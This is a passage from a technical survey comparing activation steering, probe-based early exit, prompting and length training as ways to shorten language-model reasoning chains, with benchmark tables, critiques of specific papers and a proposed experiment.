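| QwQ-32B | 4,508 (93.8%) | 3,400 (93.8%) | 3,316 (94.6%) | 2,222 (94.2%) |

ASC used 17%, 17% and 33% fewer tokens than the better of the two black-box methods on each model. This margin is larger than SEAL's over the word penalty, but it almost disappears on easy questions. On GSM8K, the 7B model wrote 536 tokens with ASC and 550 with the Chain of Draft prompt. Azizi and colleagues tried only one prompt for brevity, and prompts, like vectors, can be improved. Prompting has also beaten general steering methods in broader tests, which the next section covers.

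Azizi and colleagues' table lists SEAL at 2,661 tokens and 89.4% for the 7B model, the same figures that Chen, Zhang and colleagues reported from an unmodified baseline of 3,389 tokens. Azizi and colleagues' own baseline was 3,984 tokens, so they apparently copied the SEAL figures instead of rerunning the method, and those figures are not comparable with their own results. They also report a 2.73-fold speed-up on the 8B model, but this figure probably belongs to the 7B model. The 8B model's 34% cut in tokens would make it about 1.5 times faster, while the 7B model's 61% cut would make it about 2.6 times faster.

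Azizi and colleagues say that ASC can be combined with early exit or with training for brevity, but they did not test either. Developers who already use the methods in the previous section need the results of such a test. A model trained to answer in 2,500 tokens has already dropped most of its "Wait" paragraphs, as word counts by Liu, Dong and colleagues showed, so steering may have little of the long style left to remove.

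### Choosing the strength

The steering strength α is the main parameter to tune, and the right value differs between models. ASC used 0.275 on the 7B model, 0.46 on the 8B and 0.50 on QwQ-32B, steering at layer 21 in the two smaller models and layer 57 in the largest. When Azizi and colleagues gradually raised α on the 7B model, small values shortened the chains with almost no loss of accuracy. Beyond a certain point, the chains kept getting shorter but accuracy dropped sharply.

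Finding that point normally takes a full run of the benchmark for every value of α. Azizi and colleagues calculate it instead. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. If steering moves the list of logits by a distance d, the probabilities change by at most d²/4, measured as KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a small push, d is about α·a, where a is how fast the logits move in the steering direction. Setting a limit ε on the change gives

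α ≤ 2√ε / a

Azizi and colleagues used ε = 0.001. With that value and a hypothetical a = 0.2, the limit is 2 × 0.0316/0.2 ≈ 0.32. Their full formula lowers this a little to allow for changes in a as the push grows. They estimate a from 50 sets of activations, which takes a few seconds. On the 7B model, the calculated limit was close to the point where accuracy began to drop.

This saves a good deal of tuning, but it does not guarantee accuracy, because the limit applies to each token separately. Over a chain of 4,000 tokens, a change of 0.001 per token can add up to 4, which is enough to produce a completely different chain. Steering is meant to change the chain, but only a test can show whether the new one still reaches the right answer. Choosing the layer also requires experiments.

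Zhang, Wu and colleagues, several of whom work at Together AI, a company that runs models for customers, remove α altogether. They argue that tuning it for each model makes steering impractical. Their method, CREST, works on attention heads, the parts of each layer that gather information from earlier tokens. They train a probe on every head to tell straightforward steps from those that contain words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", keep the heads whose probes do best, and compute for each the average activation v during the second kind of step. After each paragraph, CREST removes the part of the activation that points along v and stretches what is left back to its original length:

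h′ = (‖h‖/‖u‖)·u, where u = h − (h·v)v

Here v has length 1, and h·v is the size of the part to remove. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), then u is (0, 4) and the result is (0, 5), which has the same length as h.

On the 7B distilled model, CREST saved 31% to 34% of tokens on MATH-500 and two sets of AIME problems without losing accuracy. It also beat Dynasor, the black-box rule that stops when successive trial answers agree, in most of these comparisons. On the 1.5B model, Dynasor did better on MATH-500, scoring 89.0% with 3,267 tokens, while CREST scored 84.8% with 4,106. The paper's largest accuracy gain, 17.5 points on the AMC 2023 competition, is probably only seven more correct answers, because the scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests a 40-question test. For the 1.5B model on AIME 2025, one table shows a rise from 20.0% to 30.0% and another a rise from 17.0% to 20.3%, which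 indicates how noisy these benchmarks are.

CREST still has one setting, the share of heads to steer. Zhang, Wu and colleagues chose 38% because it worked best on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, and then reported results on the same problems.

The savings are smaller on newer models. With Qwen3-30B, CREST saved 8.6% of tokens on AIME problems and nothing on programming problems (15,307 tokens before, 15,317 after). With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, it saved 22% on AIME 2025 and 8% on the earlier AIME problems. The distilled models may waste more tokens than models that companies have trained more carefully. If so, savings measured on distilled models overstate the benefit of steering a deployed model.

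### Steering by the difficulty of the question

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, asked whether a model plans the length of its reasoning before it begins. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the marker that opens the thinking to predict how many thinking tokens the model would write. On MATH questions, the predicted and actual lengths had a correlation of 0.84 for one distilled model, and more than 0.8 for models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

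The MATH benchmark has five difficulty levels. Sheng and colleagues subtracted the average activation for level 1 from the average for each higher level, which gave four vectors pointing in almost exactly the same direction. The vectors were longer for harder questions, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the model wrote. The researchers averaged the four vectors, multiplied the result by a strength λ, and added it to the activations at every layer and token. A positive λ lengthened the thinking and a negative λ shortened it, while the final answers stayed the same length.

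Steering saves tokens on easy questions. Sheng and colleagues report large cuts in thinking tokens without harm to accuracy on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on the level 1 problems in MATH-500. They show these results only in a chart, without exact numbers. In one example, the 32B distilled model was asked to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. Without steering, it noticed that each pair adds up to −1, got −50, and then checked the result by two other methods, using 2,253 tokens in all. With steering, it paired the terms, got −50 and stopped.

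Harder questions are another matter. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| GPQA Diamond | λ = 0 | λ = −0.05 | λ = −0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B distilled | 6,998 (33.9%) | 6,244 (28.1%) | 2,756 (12.3%) |
| 32B distilled | 5,881 (55.8%) | 4,696 (44.7%) | 297 (19.3%) |
| QwQ-32B | 8,088 (60.6%) | 7,473 (59.8%) | 6,827 (58.8%) |

At λ = −0.15, QwQ-32B used 16% fewer tokens and lost 1.8 points of accuracy, a trade some developers would accept. At λ = −0.05, the 32B distilled model used 20% fewer tokens but lost 11 points. Several steered models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, probably because many of their outputs contained no usable answer. A Llama-based 8B model needed a λ ten times smaller, and at −0.02 it lost 7.6 points on MATH-500 while using 12% fewer tokens. No single steering strength works for every model, and a strength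 that works on easy questions lowers accuracy on hard ones.

A developer would therefore need to know in advance which questions are easy. The length probe might provide this, and Sheng and colleagues suggest sending a question to a smaller model when the probe predicts overthinking. They did not compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the question's text. Because difficulty and length are correlated on MATH, such a classifier might predict length nearly as well, in which case reading activations would add little to routing.

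Sheng and colleagues tested one black-box substitute for the steering vector. Steering shortens the thinking partly by raising the logit of the marker that closes it, so they tried changing that logit directly. Doubling it on the 7B model cut the thinking from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but the final answers grew from 386 tokens to 5,795 and accuracy fell from 92.2% to 56.2%. The model apparently continued to reason after the marker. On the 14B model, doubling changed almost nothing. They conclude that the closing marker's logit results from the plan rather than causing it. The test is crude because the effect of multiplying a logit depends on its starting value. Adding a constant would have been a fairer comparison.

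### Probes that decide when to stop

The probe of Zhang and colleagues from the first section turns e, the last-layer activations at an intermediate answer, into a score:

p = σ(ReLU(eW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂)

The weights W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ are learned in training, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ converts the result to a probability. Training used at most 1,000 questions per benchmark. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash found the answer in each piece and marked it right or wrong.

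They tested the exit rule with the 8B Llama-based distilled model on MATH-500. Accuracy with full thinking was 88.6%. A threshold of 0.9 on p saved 19% of tokens at the same accuracy, and a threshold of 0.85 saved 24% at 88.2% accuracy. Their baseline stopped after the same fixed number of answers on every question. When it used as many tokens as the probe with a threshold of 0.8, its accuracy was about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe.

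That baseline is easy to beat because it allows the same number of attempts for a simple sum as for a competition problem. DEER, which uses only output probabilities, is a stronger baseline. In Azizi and colleagues' table, which covers the same model and the same 500 problems, DEER saved 20% of tokens with accuracy unchanged at 89.2%. The probe saved about as much at equal accuracy, though the comparison is only approximate because the two experiments used different sampling settings and length limits.

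In principle, the probe takes less compute than DEER. DEER has to interrupt the model and generate a trial answer, while the probe needs one small calculation on activations that the model has already computed. But Zhang and colleagues never ran their rule live. They generated complete chains, found the point where the probe would have stopped, and counted the tokens up to there. In a live system, something other than Gemini would have to recognise when the model has reached an answer, and the 24% figure doesn't include the compute for that step.

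The probe's scores are well calibrated on the kind of question it was trained on, so answers it scores at 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. For the 8B model, the average gap between score and accuracy was 0.03 on MATH but 0.28 on AIME with the same probe, so a threshold of 0.85 doesn't correspond to the same accuracy on both. The gap probably grew because 77% of the model's intermediate answers are correct on MATH and only 35% on AIME, which leads a probe trained on MATH to score AIME answers too high. Transfer between mathematics and logic puzzles was also unreliable. A probe trained on GSM8K ranked right answers above wrong ones only 56% of the time on the logic set, where chance is 50%.

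Probes can also predict whether an answer will be right before the model writes it. Zhang and colleagues trained one on activations from the middle of a piece of reasoning. Its accuracy was 14 points below its peak of 79% when a tenth of the piece was complete, and 5 points below at 95%. The result is interesting for understanding the model, but the peak is modest, since always predicting "correct" would be right about 77% of the time.

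*Reasoning Theater* reports a much larger saving. On MMLU, its probe exit used 68% fewer tokens than the same model thinking in full, while keeping 97% of its performance. However, multiple-choice questions make the probe's task easier, because it only has to detect which of a few options the model favours, and the model can answer many MMLU questions from memory. Prompting the model to answer immediately, or training it to skip thinking on easy questions, would save many of the same tokens. Since the probe exit loses 3% of performance, it should also be compared with the same model on a lower token budget.

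Work on the commitment boundary, the point in a chain of thought where the model settles on its answer, shows how a probe's threshold trades accuracy for token savings. The probe saved up to 55% of tokens at its most aggressive setting, and 26% at a cautious setting that kept 98% of full accuracy. The 26% saving is close to what Zhang and colleagues found and to what DEER saves, and is again measured against full thinking. The same probe may be more useful as a monitor, which a later section discusses.

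These methods only read activations. *Prune-to-Probe*, a recent method, instead perturbs them to test a decision. SABER, from the previous section, runs a similar test by stating in the prompt that the reasoning was wrong and checking whether the answer changes. SABER needs no access to the model's internals, so it is the natural baseline for a perturbation test.

### Adding the signal without adding delay

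SpecExit builds the stopping signal into speculative decoding, a technique that many systems already use to speed up text generation. In speculative decoding, a small component guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single run, so correct guesses give several tokens in roughly the time it takes to generate one. In SpecExit, the same small component also produces the signal to stop, so the method needs no separate check and adds little delay.

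Of the methods in this section, SpecExit is the closest to something a company could deploy. It is also harder to evaluate fairly, because part of any speed-up over ordinary generation comes from speculative decoding itself. It should be compared first with the same system using speculative decoding but no stopping signal, and then with the same system using a model trained for brevity.

### Fitting each model again

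Vectors transfer well between tasks on a single model. SEAL's vector came from mathematics problems and still shortened the 7B model's programming answers by 13%. ASC's vectors from GSM8K and MATH-500 pointed in nearly the same direction, and replacing the MATH-500 vector with the GSM8K one when testing on MATH-500 added only 88 tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. This also addresses a concern about ASC's design, since Azizi and colleagues drew their 50 calibration questions from the benchmarks they tested on.

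A team has to compute the steering vector or train the probe again for each model whose reasoning it wants to shorten, because each model learns its own activations. A direction that means "stop checking" in one model has no particular meaning in another. When *To Reason but Not to Stop* applied SEAL, it built another vector from new chains of thought on a different set of mathematics problems. Further training of the same model could also change the direction.

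Refitting takes little compute compared with training with a length penalty. ASC needs 50 pairs of reasoning chains, and SEAL needs 1,000 solved problems. Checking the result takes more work, because in Sheng and colleagues' results a steering strength that one model tolerates can lower another's score by 11 points. Steering is therefore an inexpensive way to save tokens for a developer that cannot retrain a model, such as a company running someone else's open model. A developer that trains its own models can add a length penalty to training it has to do anyway.

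## Direct comparisons between the two kinds of method

A company that cannot retrain a model can add a sentence to the prompt asking for brevity, which is simpler than steering. Few studies compare a prompt or a length penalty with an interpretability-derived method on the same model and questions, and most of those that do include only the prompt, not the length penalty.

### Steering against a request for brevity

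Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, compared prompting with general-purpose steering methods on five kinds of task, including shortening a model's reasoning. For that task they took 64 problems from the MATH training set. For each problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote a long solution, listed its essential steps, and rewrote it concisely using the same approach. They kept a pair of solutions only if both reached the right answer, the long one was two to five times the length of the short one, and the short one retained at least 80% of the essential steps.

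They then used several methods to build steering vectors from the activations on the long and short solutions. For example, CAA averages the differences between the two sets of activations. The linear probe method trains a classifier to tell short solutions from long ones and uses its weights as the steering direction. They tested all methods on MATH-500, and only the prompting condition included an instruction to be brief. The table gives the change in reasoning length, with accuracy in brackets, for the prompt and for the internal method that shortened reasoning most on each model.

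| Model | Unmodified | Prompt for brevity | Strongest internal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | (80.6%) | −41.5% (77.0%) | −3.2% (81.8%), CAA |
| Llama-3.1-8B | (50.6%) | −29.6% (47.2%) | −22.8% (33.8%), linear probe |
| Gemma-2-9B | (48.4%) | −38.4% (43.8%) | −2.3% (48.4%), linear probe |

On Llama, the prompt saved more tokens than the linear probe's direction, and its accuracy was 13 points higher. On Qwen and Gemma, neither method was better on both measures. The prompt saved far more tokens but lost 3.6 and 4.6 points of accuracy, respectively, while the vectors saved almost no tokens and lost no accuracy.

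A rough comparison at equal length is still possible because a developer can use the prompt on only some requests. On Qwen, adding it to one in 13 requests, chosen at random, would save 3.2%, the same as CAA, and lower accuracy by about 0.3 points to 80.3%. CAA scored 81.8%, which is seven or eight more correct answers out of 500. Steering may have a small advantage on Qwen for a developer who accepts no loss of accuracy, but it saves only 3.2%. On Llama, the same calculation gives the prompt an accuracy of 48.0% at a saving of 22.8%, against 33.8% for the linear probe.

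In another of the benchmark's length tests, Cai and colleagues asked for answers of exactly one sentence. Llama complied 93% of the time when prompted and at most 29% of the time when steered. For Gemma the figures were 86% and 13%. The team picked each steering method's best layer and strength on the same 200 questions they reported, which should have favored steering. Steering did beat prompting on some other tasks. On AIME 2024, Qwen answered 3 of 30 questions correctly at baseline, 6 with a prompt, and 8 with a vector built to improve reasoning.

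Cai and colleagues also prove a result that seems to favour steering. Consider one point in the model's computation. Let s be the direction in which a push to the activations raises a score for brevity fastest, Ps what remains of s after removing any part that would change accuracy, and B the size of the largest allowed push. For small pushes, the gain in the score is at most

gain ≤ B·‖Ps‖

and a push of size B along Ps reaches this limit. Suppose s = (3, 4), accuracy depends only on the second number, and B = 0.5. Then Ps = (3, 0), the best push is (0.5, 0), and the gain is 1.5. A prompt that affected the model only through such a push could not beat the best steering vector.

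An instruction in a real prompt stays in the context, where the model can use it at every later token, whereas the theorem holds the rest of the context fixed. The best steering direction can also differ between contexts, but the steering methods in the benchmark reuse a single vector. The theorem therefore implies that a good enough vector exists for each context, while the experiment tests whether 64 pairs of solutions are enough to find one vector that works in all of them.

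The results are weak evidence about overthinking. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B are not reasoning models, and Cai and colleagues switched off Qwen's thinking mode and capped every answer at 3,072 tokens. None of the models wrote the long, self-doubting chains that SEAL, ASC and CREST target, and the benchmark did not include those methods. The benchmark's vectors encode the difference between a wordy textbook solution and a terse one, which a plain instruction already conveys well.

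### The same contest on reasoning models

Hou, Li and You (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space*, tested prompts, stopping rules and steering on models that think at length. Their own method keeps the activations inside a region instead of pushing them along one direction. To find the region, they had the model solve 300 training problems twice, once normally and once with the correct answer and a request to be concise. They recorded the activations at each paragraph break and compressed them to between 10 and 16 numbers. The concise solutions clustered together, with the ordinary ones spread around them. Eight flat boundaries around the cluster define the region.

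While the model runs, the method checks the activations at each paragraph break. If they lie outside the region, it moves them to the nearest point inside. For example, if the activations were just two numbers and the region were x ≤ 2, the method would move a state at (5, 1) to (2, 1) and leave a state at (1, 1) where it is, whereas a fixed steering vector would move both.

The black-box baselines were the DEER rule, which stops after a confident trial answer, and a prompt that asks for concise thinking. The steering baselines were SEAL; STIR, which chooses from a library of vectors; and ReBalance, which adjusts a vector's strength according to the model's confidence. The table gives average tokens on MATH-500, with accuracy in brackets.

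| Method | 7B distilled | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3,647 (91.6%) | 4,587 (95.2%) | 4,559 (96.2%) |
| Concise prompt | 3,225 (91.8%) | 3,834 (95.4%) | 3,623 (96.5%) |
| DEER | 2,245 (89.6%) | 3,947 (94.8%) | 3,262 (94.4%) |
| SEAL | 2,838 (90.6%) | 4,015 (94.6%) | 3,788 (95.4%) |
| STIR | 2,669 (88.2%) | 4,075 (91.4%) | 3,825 (92.4%) |
| ReBalance | 3,384 (92.1%) | 4,137 (95.2%) | 4,222 (95.4%) |
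| Projection into the region | 2,599 (92.2%) | 3,550 (95.8%) | 3,510 (96.8%) |

On both Qwen3 models, the prompt beat all three earlier steering methods on both tokens and accuracy. Only the new projection beat the prompt. It used 19% fewer tokens than the prompt on the 7B distilled model and 23% fewer on the 1.5B one, but 7% fewer on Qwen3-4B and 3% fewer on Qwen3-14B. The Qwen3 results are more relevant because those models are closer to what a company would deploy. On AIME 2025, the projection used about 8% fewer tokens than the prompt on both Qwen3 models and scored 3.3 points higher on the 4B model and 0.8 points higher on the 14B.

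Tuning may have given the projection some advantage. Hou and colleagues ran the rival methods with their default settings, which SEAL's team had tuned for older models in SEAL's case, but they explored the projection's own settings on MATH-500, the benchmark in the table. Their main results don't include the prompt and the projection together, though a developer could use both.

Hou and colleagues also measured response time, which fell from an average of 5.51 seconds per request to 4.14 with Qwen3-14B. Their first implementation calculated each projection with a general-purpose solver and reached only 4.88 seconds, although its answers were almost as short (3,520 tokens, against 3,484). The same edit to the activations therefore cut response time by 11% or 25%, depending on engineering that a prompt doesn't need.

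Vitenko compared steering with output-based stopping on a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. Every method had the same questions and token budget, and the token counts included the trial answers that DEER generates and discards. At half strength, Vitenko's direction had a trade-off between tokens and accuracy that was intermediate between SEAL's and DEER's. Vitenko also translated the direction into the activations of four sizes of Qwen3 model, the largest with 235 billion parameters, and tuned its strength. At every size, it saved 30–35% of tokens on 400 MATH problems but lost 3 to 7 points of accuracy on competition problems.

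### Why a better forecast is not yet a saving

Activations may still hold information that outputs lack. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tested this on 1,500 MATH problems, half easy (levels 1 and 2) and half hard (levels 4 and 5). Two 8-billion-parameter models, including Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, answered the problems. David trained a linear probe to predict whether the final answer would be right, using the last-layer activations of the four most recent tokens at a fixed number of tokens into each response.

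The measure is AUC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gets 0.5. After four tokens the probe reached 0.84. David's output-based baseline, which combined the entropy of the next token with the length of the text so far, reached 0.59 after eight tokens, more than 0.21 below the probe. At around 32 tokens the gap was 0.39.

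The baseline is weak at this stage. After eight tokens, all the chains are the same length, so length barely distinguishes them, and the comparison is mostly between a full vector of activations and the entropy of one token. After four tokens, the model has barely begun to reason, so most of the information available to the probe is about the question.

Some of the probe's 0.84 AUC could come from recognising hard questions. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor that guessed "right" for every easy problem and "wrong" for every hard one would be correct 76.5% of the time and have an AUC of about 0.77. David's probe was correct 76% of the time at four tokens. It did pick up more than which half a problem came from, since its AUC was 0.77 within the easy problems alone and 0.72 within the hard ones. But the paper does not include the natural black-box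 comparison, a small classifier that reads the text of the question.

The labels are another problem. David stopped every answer at 512 tokens, before 566 of the 1,500 chains had finished. If unfinished chains count as wrong, the probe is partly predicting which solutions will be short enough to finish.

Even a perfect version of this forecast would not be enough to decide when to stop. In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, the probe estimates Φ, the chance of being right if the model thinks to the end, but stopping depends on the gap between Φ and π, the chance of being right if it answers now. Eight tokens into a solvable problem, Φ might be 0.95 and π 0.05, so stopping would be a bad mistake even if the forecast were accurate. Zhang and colleagues' probe is closer to what is needed, because it scores the answer the model already has.

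The forecast could save tokens on questions the model is unlikely to solve. Suppose a developer wants each extra token to add at least 0.00005 to expected accuracy, and the model would write another 4,000 tokens. Continuing must then add at least 0.2, so the developer should give up on any question where Φ is less than 0.2 above π. Those questions tend to have the longest chains, so the saving could be large. But the probe would have to reliably find questions with a very low Φ, and the model solves even the hard half of David's set 32% of the time on average. David suggests using the signal to stop, reroute or rerun a solution, but reports no experiment on any of these.

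Vitenko tried to use a probe's predictions to make reasoning more efficient. At each paragraph break, the probe predicted whether the next paragraph would begin a useful check, meaning one that turns a wrong answer into a right one, with an AUC of 0.84. Neither of two attempts at selective steering improved the trade-off between accuracy and length.

A hypothetical example suggests one reason. Suppose that 5 of every 100 checks are useful. A probe with an AUC of 0.84 can typically keep 4 of the 5 useful checks while also keeping about 30% of the 95 useless ones. The model then skips about 67 useless checks and one that would have corrected a wrong answer. Whether that is a good trade depends on the price of tokens, and a cruder method might make a similar one.

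A probe can also obtain the same information as a black-box method with less computation. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut each chain of thought after every sentence, forced an answer, and read the model's confidence in that answer from its output probabilities. They labelled each sentence by whether the model had no answer yet, a temporary one, or its final one, and trained a probe to predict the label from activations. Forcing these answers during a live request would take one extra pass per sentence, while the probe uses activations the model has already computed.

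Since the labels come from outputs, the probe's contribution is to save compute. It also makes mistakes that the forced answers would not. With Qwen3-14B, it fired too early on 2% of chains from MATH-500, the benchmark it was trained on, and on up to 21% of chains from other benchmarks. The probe can still be worth using despite these errors, because trial answers take time to generate, as *SpecExit* (2025) points out.

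### Training and steering on the same model

Few studies compare interpretability methods with training the model, which is a stronger black-box method than prompts or stopping rules. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) includes one such comparison, though it tries to increase thinking rather than reduce it. It steers an 8-billion-parameter model, with thinking mode off, by adding a vector that points from the model's ordinary answers to its thinking ones. Without the vector, the model solved 19% of AIME problems and wrote about two reflection words per answer. At half strength, it wrote 12.4 reflection words per answer, about as many as a version trained by reinforcement learning, but solved 29% of the problems compared with the trained version's 43%. At full strength, the steered model solved 60%, and 24% of its answers reached the 32,000-token limit.

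The steered model thus showed as much visible reflection as the trained one but benefited less from it. This comparison doesn't measure efficiency, because it matched the models on reflection words rather than tokens. It does suggest that a steering vector can reproduce a trained model's style without all of its ability. If the same holds for brevity, steering would reproduce the short style of a length-trained model but lose some of the accuracy that training preserves.

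Hou and colleagues do not compare their projection with training models to reason more briefly. They say that such training takes a lot of compute and is "orthogonal to inference-time interventions like ours". It does take a lot of compute, but that matters only to a developer who has to do the training, and an experiment can use models that others have trained. For example, Zhao and colleagues ran L1, LASER and ThinkPrune on the same 7B distilled model that Hou and colleagues used.

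The word "orthogonal" can mean that nothing prevents a developer from using both methods. This is true, since any model has activations to edit. It can also mean that the savings are independent, and only this stronger meaning would excuse leaving out the comparison. If training removes a share a of the tokens and steering removes a share b from an untrained model, independence predicts

tokens left = T·(1 − a)·(1 − b)

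where T is the number of tokens before either. LASER took the 7B distilled model from 8,199 tokens to 3,660 across five benchmarks. Hou and colleagues' projection saved 29% on MATH-500 with the same model. If the savings were independent and the 29% held on those benchmarks, both methods together would leave about 2,600 tokens. If training had already removed everything that the projection removes, they would leave 3,660. An experiment could easily tell these apart.

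There is reason to expect the two kinds of method to overlap. Hou and colleagues found that their projection mostly suppresses repeated self-verification and changes of approach. Word counts by Liu, Dong and colleagues showed that training suppresses the same habits. Training can also teach a model a stopping rule. *Step-GRPO* (2026) builds early exit into reinforcement learning by cutting some chains short, so that the model trains on short chains that still reach the right answer. Without those shortened chains, the model still used fewer tokens but lost accuracy. The paper suggests that the signal to stop is unfamiliar to a model that has not been trained to stop early. A probe that interrupts a model from outside may have the same problem.

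Training with a length penalty could also leave many tokens for a probe to remove. The penalty works on whole answers and on averages, and it gives the model no signal about whether its answer to the current question is right. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that removable tokens remain, in a comparison of several length-trained models. On Qwen3-0.6B, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, the unmodified model wrote 5,890 tokens and scored 40.7%. The L1 model wrote 4,573 and scored 43.2%, and the model trained with the paper's own method wrote 2,023 and scored 42.3%. More than half of L1's tokens could therefore be removed at roughly equal accuracy, although the method that removed them was also black-box.

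Their signal, TokenProbe, is not a probe in the sense used here. It reads output probabilities. For each token, they take the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, subtract the average over the whole answer, and divide by the standard deviation:

score = (log p − mean)/standard deviation

For four tokens with log probabilities −0.1, −0.2, −0.1 and −2.0, the mean is −0.6, the standard deviation is about 0.81, and the scores are 0.62, 0.49, 0.62 and −1.73. TokenProbe is the share of tokens with a positive score, here 0.75. Training then protects the stretches of text with the highest scores and penalises the rest once an answer exceeds its length budget.

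In one chain that Zeng and colleagues examined, two early uses of "Wait" had positive scores and corrected real mistakes, while two later ones scored about −4 and made no progress. Vitenko's fixed direction could not distinguish the two kinds. This is only one chain, but a signal already available in the model's output that separates useful doubt from useless doubt would be a strong rival to any probe.

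Zeng and colleagues' comparison is flawed because it stopped every answer at 8,192 tokens, and the unmodified models often needed more. Under that limit, Qwen3-4B scored 30.0% on AIME 2025 before training and 33.3% after, with 2,253 tokens. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, the same model scored 60.2% on the same competition with about 16,800 tokens. Training that seems to preserve accuracy under the limit therefore loses about half the accuracy of full thinking on the hardest problems. DEER also scored 0% on two of the four benchmarks, where the unmodified model scored 37% and 40%. This looks more like a fault in the set-up than a weakness of the rule.

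The table's most important limitation for judging whether the two kinds of method give independent gains is that it includes no method that reads or edits activations. It compares length training with output-based stopping and with skipping thought, each applied alone. Hou and colleagues compare steering with prompts and output-based stopping. Together the two papers cover nearly every method, but neither combines the two kinds, which is necessary to test whether their gains are independent.

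### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would test two versions of a reasoning model, one as released and one trained further for brevity. Each version should be run in three ways: alone, with an output-based stopping rule such as DEER, and with a probe or a steering vector. Qwen3-14B is a better choice than a distilled model, because the projection's margin over a prompt was much smaller on Qwen3-14B.

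The length training should be strong, because a weak penalty leaves so many unnecessary tokens that any method added to it would look useful. Zhao and colleagues' recipe, which fine-tunes a model on its own short correct answers, takes little compute and is among the best in the comparisons above. The comparison should also include models trained at several length limits, because a developer who wants to save another 5% of tokens can always train with a slightly stricter limit. In the invented example in the first section, a length-trained model used 5,000 tokens and a probe reduced that to 4,750. If a stricter limit reached 4,700 tokens at the same accuracy, the probe's counterfactual gain would be zero. If the stricter limit lost accuracy and DEER on the trained model reached 4,800, the gain would be 50 tokens.

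Researchers would have to fit the probe or vector again on the trained model. The old one may fail because training changed the activations, whether or not the trained model still overthinks. Zeng and colleagues found that the relation between confidence and correctness can reverse after a change in training, so output-based rules need new thresholds too. Both kinds of method should get the same number of tuning runs, on questions that do not appear in the test.

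When a steering method also produces training data, the right control is training on similar data produced without steering. Vitenko's experiment compares student models trained on steered chains of thought with others trained on matched natural ones.

The test needs more than 500 questions. If adding a probe changed the outcome on 6% of questions, about half for the better, the uncertainty in the accuracy difference on MATH-500 would be about ±2.1 points, larger than most of the differences in the tables above. Reducing it to ±1 point takes about 2,300 questions. Vitenko fixed an accuracy tolerance of 2 points before testing, and a similar rule here would stop researchers from choosing a threshold after seeing which one favours their method. Results for easy and hard questions should appear separately, because nearly every method here saves most on the easy ones and loses most on the hard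 ones.

Running ten conditions on 2,300 questions at 3,000 tokens each would take 69 million tokens. At the speed Hou and colleagues measured for the 7B distilled model, about 2,650 tokens a second, that would take a little over seven hours. A larger model would be slower, and repeated samples would multiply the time, but the whole test would still take far less computing than training with a length penalty.

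The probe's saving on the trained model divided by its saving on the original model shows how much the probe's benefit overlaps with that of training. A ratio near 1 would support Hou and colleagues' claim, and a ratio near 0 would mean that training already provides almost all of the probe's saving. In the invented example, the ratio is 5% divided by 40%, or about 0.13. A developer deciding whether to build a probe also needs to know how much it saves over the best output-based rule on the trained model at equal accuracy, in both tokens and seconds per request.

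## Measurements of how much saving is left for a better stopping signal

Until someone runs that experiment, hindsight measurements can bound the saving it might show. Researchers who know the correct answers can cut a reasoning chain at many points, ask the model for an answer at each one, and see where it could have stopped.

### How OTBench measures overthinking

Guan and colleagues built a benchmark called OTBench in October 2026 to measure how much a better stopping signal could save. They split each chain of thought at its blank lines and merge short neighbouring pieces until the pieces average about 256 tokens. After every piece, they end the thinking and have the model write its answer 16 times. The share of correct answers estimates π, the probability of being right if the model stops there. They also test the model with no thinking and with the complete chain.

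Let P(k) be the share of right answers after k pieces, L(k) the number of thinking tokens up to that point, and n the number of pieces in the whole chain. If k* is the earliest point at which P reaches its highest value, the two metrics are

overthinking ratio = 1 − L(k*)/L(n)

accuracy degradation = P(k*) − P(n)

Suppose a chain has 2,000 tokens and the model is tested at 0, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens. If it gives 4, 10, 15, 15 and 14 right answers out of 16, accuracy first peaks at 1,000 tokens. The overthinking ratio is 50%, and the accuracy degradation is 1/16, or about 6 percentage points.

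Guan and colleagues measured six open models: GPT-OSS-20B, two Qwen3 thinking models with 4 and 30 billion parameters, and the distilled R1 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Each model wrote 16 chains for each of 963 questions, 92,448 in total. The questions came from AIME 2024 to 2026 (90), MATH-500 (500), GPQA Diamond (198) and LiveCodeBench (175). The averages give each model and each benchmark group equal weight.

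| Benchmark group | Average thinking tokens | Share after the peak | Accuracy lost after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 13,121 | 57.2% | 4.88 points |
| MATH-500 | 3,678 | 78.8% | 1.83 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 5,668 | 61.4% | 16.98 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 10,659 | 59.9% | 12.42 points |
| Average | 8,281 | 64.3% | 9.03 points |

On MATH-500, the models kept generating text long after accuracy peaked but lost little accuracy, so the overthinking was mostly verbose. On GPQA Diamond, a smaller share of tokens came after the peak, but accuracy fell by 17 points. Part of that fall may be due to chance, because with only four options, a model that hasn't settled on an answer will sometimes hold the right one for a while, and the metric counts its next switch to a wrong one as a loss.

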